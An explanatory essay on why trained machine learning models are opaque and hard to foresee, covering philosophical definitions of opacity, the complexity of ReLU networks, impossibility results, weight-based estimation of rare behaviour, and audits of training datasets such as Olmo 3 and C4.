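# The opacity of machine learning: why a trained model's decisions are hard to foresee

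## What does it mean to call a trained model opaque?

Machine learning is a way of programming computers in which people supply examples of a task and an automatic procedure works out a rule for doing it. The result is a model, a function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score. Banks, hospitals and laboratories use such models, and chatbots run on very large ones. Many models are opaque, or "black boxes", which means roughly that people don't know enough to explain why the model does what it does. Beisbart (2026) writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs, or why some models do so well on new data.

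The word "opaque" covers several kinds of ignorance. A bank that hides its scoring formula from customers presents a different problem from a bank whose own engineers cannot understand the formula. Telling these problems apart takes some knowledge of how people make models.

### How training makes a model

Suppose a bank is deciding whom to lend to. A programmer could write a rule by hand to refuse anyone who earns less than 30,000 a year or has missed more than two payments in the past year. Somebody chose each of those numbers, and the bank can ask that person why.

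With machine learning, the bank instead starts from its records of past loans. Each record is an example, with some input variables (income, age, missed payments) and a label for what happened, say 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The developers choose a family of functions that all have the same form and differ only in their weights, the numbers that set how much each piece of information counts. They also choose a loss function, which measures error. A common one is the squared loss, (y − f(x))², where x is the input, y the label and f(x) the model's output. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the examples small (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*).

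The usual search method is gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose a toy credit model has only two weights, a and b, and computes risk = a × income + b × missed payments, with income measured in units of 50,000. Let a start at 0.4 and b at 0.3. A borrower with an income of 1 and two missed payments gets a risk score of 1.0, a confident prediction of default. But this borrower repaid, so the label is 0 and the squared loss is 1. The slope of the loss is 2 for a and 4 for b. With a learning rate of 0.05, a small number that the developers set, a drops to 0.3 and b to 0.1. The same borrower now scores 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.25. Training repeats such steps across all the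 examples, usually many times over. After enough steps, a would probably turn negative, since people with higher incomes tend to default less.

Afterwards the developers try the model on a test set of examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they usually put it to use; otherwise they change some settings, such as the learning rate or the family of functions, and train again.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that developers choose a model's general design, learning algorithm and data, but the training procedure sets the final weights. Zednik regards this as a great advantage, because machine learning often finds subtle and unintuitive solutions that people would be unlikely to reach by older methods. It also means that developers may not know what a weight contributes, because they did not set it themselves.

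That hardly matters in the toy model, where anyone can look at the two weights and see that missed payments push the risk up. Most models that people call opaque are neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. According to Buijsman and Durán's *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (2024), a typical machine learning model has millions of weights and the largest neural networks have trillions, which is too many for anyone to monitor directly while training adjusts them.

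A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of a text from the text before it. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself contains the right answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that have had further training. The training datasets of the leading models are so large and varied that no one can audit them exhaustively, as *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) notes.

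Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand of its own letters to customers. This changes the weights again, and as before, nobody picks their values.

### Opaque to whom, and when?

The most influential definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science, not machine learning. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys's 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, had used a single term for both senses,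 which Humphreys later thought it useful to separate.

Whether a process counts as opaque depends largely on what makes an element relevant, but Humphreys says little about that, except that it depends on the kind of process. It also depends on the person. A step in a mathematical proof, for example, may be an essential part of the justification for one reader and too trivial to mention for another. On Zednik's reading, an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain the output or another step leading to it.

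The same loan model can therefore be opaque to one person and clear enough to another, and Zednik describes what each person needs to know. A teller who types in applications has to know that the date of birth is entered as year, month, day. A back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. Applicants want to know which of their circumstances counted against them, and a regulator wants to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. Only the engineer who must repair the model needs to know about the variables between input and output. A complete printout of the weights would be useless to the teller and the applicant, and of little use to the regulator.

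A model's opacity can also change over time. A new method of analysis can make a model less opaque to its developers than it was a month earlier. Opacity can also grow, even when the program stays the same. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still run on. Its last generation of programmers is retiring, and companies now lack people who can understand and maintain the old code.

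The definition of essential opacity does not refer to a particular time, which makes it a much stronger claim. Humphreys writes that the speed and complexity of most simulations put them beyond what people, even working in groups, can reproduce or understand "in practice", and Zednik accordingly takes the impossibility to be practical. It depends on limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), argues that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for a person to follow, but a person can read the log afterwards. The obstacle is size, because checking a long program line by line could take more than a human lifetime. So a person who calls the bank's model essentially opaque is partly predicting what future tools will be able to do, and evidence that nobody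 understands the model today is not enough to establish that claim.

Some philosophers think Humphreys's approach puts too much weight on the person. Mann and colleagues point out that a deep neural network is objectively more opaque than a hand-coded set of rules, and that removing a person's limitations is not always the best remedy. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved. Beisbart (2021) finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes treating opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding.

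These objections have some force, since it would be odd to explain the difference between a two-weight formula and a billion-weight network only in terms of the reader. But the two ideas are reasonably compatible. Some models are harder for everyone to understand, and how well a particular person understands one still depends on what that person knows, needs and has time for. The relative definition is also useful in practice because anyone who uses it has to specify who lacks which piece of knowledge, details that are missing from the statement "the model is a black box."

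### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, each with a different cause, and most later writers start from them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them in full. The first form is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, because reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third comes from how the algorithms work at the scale at which people use them. Training optimises a great many numbers at once, and nothing in the procedure keeps the result in a form that suits human reasoning.

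A credit-scoring model can be opaque in all three ways. The lender may keep the model secret to protect its intellectual property, to stop applicants from gaming the score, or to hide something unlawful. Outsiders then have to work backwards from the scores. Mann and colleagues cite a project that tried this with SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, and published its first results in 2018. Even if the lender published everything, most applicants could not read the code. A software engineer could, but if the model were a large neural network, the engineer would find a long list of weights and still not know which facts about the application led to the refusal.

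Burrell separated the forms because they call for different remedies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) discusses how to address each one. Education can reduce technical illiteracy, and so can independent experts who advise the people affected. For the third form, the main approach is to use a model that people can interpret, though it may be less accurate. Secrecy is hard to eliminate because companies and governments have an interest in it.

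The difference that matters most for foresight is that only the third form of opacity affects the people who built the model. Secrecy and illiteracy don't affect the lender's own engineers, who have the code and can read it. If those were the only kinds of opacity, someone would always know what the model was going to do, and the problem would be getting that person to tell others.

These forms of opacity overlap in practice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) stresses that technical opacity is partly a choice, because the organisation that makes the decisions also picks the algorithm, and that this opacity may help the organisation avoid accountability. A lender that trained a large network when a short formula would have been nearly as accurate has a weak defence in saying that the network is inscrutable. There are also other forms. Mann and colleagues count eight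 sources of opacity, including missing tools, lost knowledge, and experts' dependence on colleagues whose work they cannot check. This last source qualifies the earlier point about engineers, since a bank's team may rely on software libraries that none of its members has ever examined.

### Knowing the rule, the code or the run

Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and looks only at the opacity that skilled people face even with full access. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, each a kind of knowledge about a system that such people might have or lack.

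*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. One sentence is enough to state the algorithm for the hand-written loan rule. A trained model is trickier because, as Creel notes, it involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. The bank's engineers know the first because they chose it. They can correctly describe it as "gradient descent on the squared loss" without being able to state the rule by which the finished network sorts applicants.

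*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. With the weights and an application in hand, an engineer could in principle trace every neuron's response through a small network and arrive at the score. The engineer would still not know how much each neuron contributed to the result, or why this combination of weights sorts borrowers well. Software that involves no learning can also be structurally opaque. In Creel's example, cosmologists computed the same function with two standard packages, got different results, and so discovered coding errors unknown to their field. A similar error at the bank might be a library function that silently treats a blank income field as zero.

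*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel describes telescopes on balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the measurements. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. A loan applicant is more likely to suffer from bad data, such as a file that mixes up two people with the same name. Creel's example of bad data is the risk score that courts use to predict reoffending. Such scores often use the number of prior arrests, and where the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence, the scores reflect that skew. To find it, an examiner has to know how the data was collected.

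Creel holds that a person can have any one of these kinds without the others. *Contextual Trust* (2023) objects that they are not always so separate, because in some settings the source code may also give an acceptable description of the algorithm, and a copy of the input data gives some run transparency without access to the hardware. Both points seem right, and the first helps show how trained models differ from hand-written programs. Someone who reads the code for the hand-written loan rule knows the rule, because the two are more or less the same. A neural network's code only describes how to multiply and add. Everything specific to lending is in the weights, which no programmer wrote.

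### Three questions about one model

"Nobody knows what the model will do" can express at least three complaints, each about a different stage of training or use. Before training, the bank has its records and settings but no weights, and it may ask how accurate the model will be, which variables it will rely on, and whether it will develop unwanted behavior. After training, the weights are fixed, and the question is what this model will do with new applicants, including applicants unlike any in the test set. After the model has rejected an applicant, that person may ask why.

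Philosophers have drawn related distinctions. Stein and Raidl separate learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, from prediction opacity, which concerns the patterns the trained model encodes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects similar pairs from other authors, such as Florian Boge's contrast between how a network learns and what it learns. These distinctions separate the training process from the model it produces, but they do not separate predicting what the model will do from explaining what it has already done, which are different tasks for a bank or a regulator.

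Answering one of the three questions can leave the others unanswered. An auditor might run ten thousand old applications through the model and find that it refuses most people under 25. The auditor can now predict with fair confidence that the model will refuse another applicant in that age group, but cannot yet say whether the cause is age itself or the short credit history that usually comes with it.

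A single outcome can also be easy to explain when the rest of the system is not. Creel warns against judging a whole system by its most easily traced path, and mentions the example of a failure that immediately produces an error message. An application with a missing date of birth might fail this way, and the explanation would reveal nothing about the other applicants. As for the first question, a person could know every setting and every training example and still be unable to predict the resulting weights, because of the dynamics of training.

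To foresee what its finished model will do, the bank must be able to say in advance how the model will treat whole classes of applicants the bank has not yet seen. This takes more than running the model, since anyone with access can type in an application and read off the score. Creel observes in a note that, for some systems, there may be no shorter way to get the output than to carry out the computation. Whether it is reasonable to use the model without being able to foresee its decisions is a separate question.

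The complaint that nobody knows which data the model "selected" is similarly ambiguous. It may refer to the data used in training. Perhaps the bank bought its loan records from a broker and has no list of where they came from. Even its own records are incomplete, because they show repayment only for people who received a loan, not how the applicants it refused would have done. Or the complaint may refer to which of the available inputs the model came to rely on. A bank can have a complete inventory of its training records without knowing whether the model relies mainly on income or postcode. Better record-keeping would solve the first problem but do very little for the second, because records don't show how the model's weights use the data.

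## If the code and the weights can be read, why is the behaviour still hard to foresee?

A network with a million weights needs roughly a million multiplications to score one loan application, and a laptop does that almost instantly. But the result applies only to that application. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant with no missed payments could ever get a risk score above 0.9. If the form has 20 fields with 100 possible values each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible applications. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe to score them all.

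So the bank has to reason about many applications at once. This is easy with the toy formula, risk = a × income + b × missed payments. If a is negative and b is positive, whoever has the lowest income and the most missed payments gets the highest score, and the bank can tell this without calculating any scores. This kind of reasoning rarely works for neural networks, because each neuron applies a simple fixed function to its total.

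### One network, many formulas

The most common of these functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total as it is, so for any given input each neuron is either off or on. With a given set of neurons on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum, much like the toy formula. A different input may turn some neurons on or off, which changes the weighted sum.

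Søgaard (2024) works through a chain of two such switches in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. The first turns any number x above 30 into 3x + 4 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it by four and adds three. Inputs up to 15 come out unchanged, inputs above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and inputs above 30 become 12x + 19. Two switches allow four on-off patterns, but only three occur here because any number that turns on the first switch also turns on the second.

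Thirty neurons allow up to 2³⁰ patterns, or about 1.07 billion, each with its own formula. Checking one formula per second would take 34 years. The real number can be much smaller. If all 30 neurons sit in one layer and the model has just two input variables, each neuron switches along a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. Thirty lines cut a plane into at most 466 pieces, so at most 466 patterns can occur. But with 30 or more input variables, all 1.07 billion can occur, and networks in ordinary use have far more than 30 neurons.

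For a very small network, people can go through every piece. *AlgZoo* describes how researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, did this for one of the tiny trained networks the center published in 2026. The network has ten weights, reads two numbers and reports which is smaller. By working out where each piece's formula applies and comparing the coefficients, the researchers calculated from the weights alone that the network errs on about one input in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They do not expect this method to work for much deeper networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the next network they studied, which has 32 weights, they had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

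### Which property is to blame?

People have blamed the opacity of neural networks on their size, their nonlinearity, and the lack of any assigned meaning for their inner neurons, among other things. Søgaard asks which of these properties is enough by itself to make a model opaque, and separates two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its weights came from its training data. To test a property, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone finds transparent and considers whether the model becomes opaque. The transparent models are a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each input variable separately and then combines it.

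Size alone can cause inference-opacity. Nobody can take in a decision tree with a million nested questions. Even a model that only adds up evidence becomes hard to follow when there is enough of it. A reader can accept that eight positive words in a film review outweighed four negative ones, but not a similar account that involves thousands of words. In a neural network, reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the function unchanged. Ten neurons can be arranged in more than 3.5 million orders, so it can be hard even to tell whether two networks compute the same thing.

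Nonlinearity doesn't explain why a model is opaque, because small decision trees are nonlinear and still easy to read. A simple tax system also works much like a ReLU, with one rate up to a threshold and another above it. A long chain of ReLUs is hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes this to its length. Continuous numbers don't explain opacity either, since Naive Bayes works with probabilities and people still find it clear.

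Another possible cause of opacity is that networks spread information over many neurons. Nobody assigns a neuron to "income" or "short credit history"; each one may mix dozens of input variables, and researchers have had only partial success in interpreting the mixtures. Søgaard replies that scientists routinely use compound quantities. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself density times volume. A compound becomes unintelligible only when it combines too many things, so the problem is again size. Søgaard therefore hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

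Another *AlgZoo* network is a good test of this hypothesis, which the Alignment Research Center does not discuss. The network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers in sequence and identifies the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers found that five neurons track maxima, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one number left out. They used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But they could not explain what most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network contribute, or derive its accuracy from its weights well enough to compete with testing it.

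Søgaard could answer that 432 weights is not small, because the argument about size rests on the limits of short-term memory. The researchers were also attempting something harder than explaining the outputs in general terms. Still, Søgaard says that older models for estimating customer risk had hundreds or thousands of weights. A Naive Bayes model of that size can at least be read one weight at a time, whereas the neurons in the 432-weight network feed into one another, so the effect of each weight depends on many of the others.

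The interaction between size and nonlinearity matters even more for foresight than for explanation. A purely additive credit model with a million input variables counts as inference-opaque, because no one can hold it in mind. But the bank can still find the model's highest possible score by setting each variable separately to the value that raises the score most, then adding up the results. Nonlinear neurons rule out this method, since the right value for one variable may depend on all the others. Size may be enough to keep a person from grasping the whole model, but size and nonlinearity together make its behaviour hard to bound.

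### Why the training run does not explain the weights

Training adds a separate difficulty. According to Søgaard, a network is training-opaque because it learns from small batches of examples in a particular order, and the order can affect the result. Even a network with only two weights has this problem, because millions of examples may have pushed each weight up and down. A number in a Naive Bayes model, by contrast, is a simple statistic of the whole dataset, which anyone can recompute. Learning in steps doesn't cause this problem if the order provably makes no difference, as with ID5R, an algorithm that updates its decision tree one example at a time but always ends with the same tree. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training history of a network with n weights and m batches has to cover at least m × n² interactions. If both numbers are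 100,000, which is modest, that is 10¹⁵ interactions.

Learning opacity, as Stein and Raidl use the term, also covers questions such as how fast the error falls and whether training succeeds at all. They trace it to feedback and to sensitivity to the starting weights and the training data.

The toy credit model from the previous section has feedback too. Its first training step changed both weights, which halved the borrower's score, so the next slopes for that borrower are 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 4. Each weight's next change depends on the current values of all the weights, and together these changes alter the slopes again. A person can follow this by hand with two weights, but researchers have struggled to find a tractable theory of the process for realistic networks, so they mostly run the training and observe what happens.

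Sensitivity to the starting point is familiar from other sciences. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology, in which x is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, and a start of 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Developers draw a network's starting weights at random, and Stein and Raidl argue that the choice of distribution matters more than the exact values drawn. They cite a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues in which a network learned with one distribution but not with another that differed in a single parameter. In other experiments, from 2010, the choice changed test error by up to 12%. Even with the same distribution, different random draws can produce equally accurate models that disagree about new cases.

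Stein and Raidl say that choosing the starting weights is often guesswork. But He and colleagues gave a rule for ReLU networks, in which each weight is drawn from a distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. This keeps signals at a steady size as they pass through the layers, and it has become standard. Theory can therefore account for at least some of a network's sensitivity to its starting weights.

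In a 2017 experiment, researchers altered one training image so slightly that the eye could not see the difference, and the retrained model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. They had designed the alteration to have this effect, so the experiment shows what is possible but gives little idea of how much an ordinary change to the data would matter.

Full access does not remove this opacity. A developer who kept the code, settings and data, including the random numbers and the order of the examples, could repeat the run and get the same weights, apart from small rounding differences, but repeating it would not explain why training produced those weights. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way. Their evidence gives more support to the claim that no theory exists yet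 than to the claim that none is possible.

In principle, everything about a model's behaviour can be worked out from its weights, even if we do not understand how training produced them. Søgaard imagines a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained network exactly. The two networks behave identically, though one has never seen any data. Knowing the training history might still make the behaviour much easier to work out.

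### What the impossibility results establish

People often cite three ideas from the theory of computation as proof that the behaviour of complex programs cannot be predicted. These ideas establish quite different things.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all computable functions have or all lack. For instance, no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output a 1. The proof depends on the fact that some programs run forever, and no method can always tell which ones.

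A fixed loan network always stops after the same number of steps, and the number of possible applications is finite, so scoring all 10⁴⁰ of them would answer any yes-or-no question about the network's decisions. That would take an absurd amount of computation, but Rice's theorem concerns whether a general method exists, however long it takes. The theorem becomes relevant when a model is part of a larger program that can run indefinitely with unlimited memory, such as a language model that keeps writing and running its own code. Even then, it excludes only a single method that works for all such programs. It does not prevent someone from proving that a particular program is safe.

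In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied the kind of question the bank asked: given a ReLU network and limits on its inputs and outputs, is there an input that satisfies them all? They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. No known method finds one quickly in every case.

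The hard part is finding the right on-off pattern among up to 2ⁿ candidates for n neurons. Once the pattern is known, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and a standard technique called linear programming quickly determines whether a suitable input exists. To show that no shortcut avoids the search in general, Katz and colleagues described how to turn a logical puzzle into a network, so that any fast method for networks would also solve the puzzle.

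Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems need so much time, but nobody has proved it. The NP-completeness proof also concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, which may be very different from the ones that training produces. Sudoku on boards of any size is NP-complete too, yet people routinely solve the puzzles in newspapers. The same paper introduced a program that splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues tried it on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU neurons and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. The program proved several of the desired properties, although some of the searches ran out of time.

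The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many computations are *irreducible*, meaning that no shortcut can produce the result with much less work than carrying out every step. His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule produces each new row from the last. For some of these rules, the only known way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row is to generate the rows before it. For most such systems, the claim rests on the failure to find a shortcut, since no one has proved that none exists.

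If a network's computation is irreducible, nobody can get its output for one application with less computation than running it takes. The bank can accept this, because one run takes very little computation. But the bank needs to know a general fact about 10⁴⁰ runs, and the irreducibility of a single run does not show that such facts are impossible to learn. Wolfram also accepts that people can predict some features of irreducible systems. The idea fits training better, because training is a long sequence in which each step depends on the one before, but people may still be able to predict its overall features.

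### Estimating behaviour from the weights

An estimate of how a model behaves on average, or how often it does something unwanted, is more informative than a single output but weaker than a guarantee about all inputs. The usual method is to run a random sample of inputs through the model and average the results. This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour, since a test of ten thousand inputs will probably miss something that happens once in a million.

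In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set out to do better than sampling by analysing a network's weights. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of why this might work. Suppose that a disaster requires three things to go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and that an analysis of the network shows them to be independent. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. The organisation conjectures that every network has some description of its structure, no longer than the network itself, that would allow a method based on deduction to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

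A single neuron's average output can sometimes be calculated directly from its weights. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the neuron outputs this sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

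In deeper layers the totals no longer follow exact bell curves. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, account for this by tracking *cumulants*, statistics that include means, covariances and measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to estimate those of each layer through to the output. It never runs the network on an input. Tracking more cumulants generally makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

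Researchers studied plain, untrained layered networks with random weights. For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. They proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if the depth is fixed and ε is small enough. The proof covers neurons whose fixed function is a polynomial. They tested ReLU networks experimentally, comparing the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples.

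At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. The algorithm also estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error under 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no event that rare.

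These factors count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code. Depth is a more basic problem. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on the methods in a contest that allowed any approach, and predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that in the first prize round, on networks 32 layers deep, the leading entries were mostly variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to give the cumulant methods a better chance. One round cannot refute a prediction about the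 best possible algorithm, but it shows that sampling was still the leading method for deep networks in 2026.

The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. The cumulant method works because, in a wide random network, departures from a bell curve are small and the higher cumulants matter progressively less. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and the algorithm cannot identify which ones. The same organisation had some success with trained models before the team turned to simpler random networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that earlier work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. But for the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest number, the Alignment Research Center wrote that merely matching sampling would be a major breakthrough.

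The researchers hope to close the gap by following the training. A second algorithm would record the structure that each training step adds to the weights, and the estimator would use this record to determine what to track. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists tools of this kind as still needed. The center expects that even if the plan worked, the record could be as large and unreadable as the network. The bank would then learn how often its model makes a certain kind of mistake, but nobody there would understand why.

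## Do developers know what data a model learned from?

Training produces the weights from examples, so studying the examples might show what the weights encode. A bank with fifty thousand loan records can read some of them. The developers of a large language model may start with hundreds of billions of web pages and rely on programs to filter them. They chose the filtering rules, but they know the resulting text only through samples, counts and searches.

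### From the web to a training set

Many companies publish little about this process. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that the institute released with their training data, code and intermediate versions.

The team started with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies public web pages. The snapshots run from mid-2013 to late 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents, each roughly the text of one page on one visit. A program then applied simple rules to drop pages that had banned words in their addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or did not seem to be in English. The length rules alone removed about 40% of the collection.

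The next step was to remove duplicates. A program found exact copies by computing a short code from each document's text and keeping one document per code. It found near-copies, such as the same article under two different headers, by comparing short runs of words and grouping documents that shared most of them. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across the collection.

| Stage | Web documents left |
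|---|---|
| Original snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After the simple rules | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The team used two small machine learning models to make the last cut, from 9.7 billion documents to 3.15 billion. One sorted pages into 24 topics. It agreed with the reference labels on about 76% of 20,000 test pages, but recognised only 57.5% of the pages labelled as adult content. The other scored each page for quality. It learned from examples of good text, mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and examples of bad text from an ordinary web collection. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a page resembles a helpful answer. Within each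 topic, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times, although it had already removed most of the duplicates found on the web.

The team also had to decide how much of each topic to include. It trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights and a different mixture of data, and used the results to fit formulas that predict test results from the mixture. A search then found the mixture with the best predicted results. The developers chose the tests and limited how often text could repeat, but the search set the proportions, which heavily favoured science and software. The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Web pages supply 76% of them, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

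Two language models screened the PDFs for private information. One checked the first page of each document for personal details, and a smaller one classified the document by type from its first 5,000 characters. Human annotators helped define the categories. Rules based on the two models' outputs then removed 4.9% of the documents, though personal details that first appear on a later page could get through.

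After the main training, the models went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens. About 57% of these came from sources that the team labels synthetic, mostly meaning that language models wrote or rewrote the text. For example, a language model wrote 100 new problems for each one in a well-known set of maths problems. The team also wanted cleaner, rewritten versions of web pages about maths. Such a dataset already existed, but it was made with Meta's Llama, whose licence would have required the new model to have "Llama" in its name. So the team redid the rewriting with Qwen3, a Chinese model, using the same instructions. The new dataset was more than twice as long as the original, and the team guesses that this is because Qwen3 is slightly "chattier".

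A person looking at one web page per second would need a century to see every page in the final mix. The developers can explain exactly how a page about bankruptcy law got its quality score, but unless they search, they don't know which pages on that subject fell into the bottom 40% or what those pages had in common. The published mix is a reconstruction of the data the team sampled during training, although Ettinger and colleagues state that it includes every token the models trained on.

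Projects from 2026 work similarly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a training set of 20.7 trillion tokens, which the developers filtered with fine-tuned language models. *FLUX* (2026) gives counts for every filter on part of one Common Crawl snapshot. Of 424.9 billion tokens, 8.8% remained, and automatic language detection removed most of the rest. These counts do not show how a filter affected the model. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small language model, the pipeline kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 records. The researchers did not train comparison models with individual filters removed, so they do not credit any filter with an improvement.

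### What audits found

Outside researchers, and sometimes the builders, have searched datasets already in use. An early case was C4, a collection of 365 million web documents that Google researchers had filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot and used to train language models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the largest single source of text in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so machine translation had probably produced many of the English versions. For several tests of text generation, such as writing summaries, the researchers also found between 2% and 25% of the reference answers in C4, where a model could have memorised them.

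C4's builders removed every document that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues recovered the removed documents and grouped a sample of 100,000 by subject. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The rule removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model based on tweets assigned these dialects, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold gap. Anyone could have read the word list beforehand, but people could see its effect on dialects only after measuring what it had removed.

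In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching and applied them to ten collections of training data. About half of the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. RedPajama contained the entire test set of COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, although 67 of the 82 tests the researchers looked for were largely or wholly absent from the four collections they searched. The largest collection, mC4-en, held an estimated 200 million email addresses. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long because someone had cut a set of maths exercises to that size. The tools also exposed bugs in the program meant to remove duplicates from the first version of Dolma, the Allen Institute's own dataset, which therefore still contained duplicates for a time.

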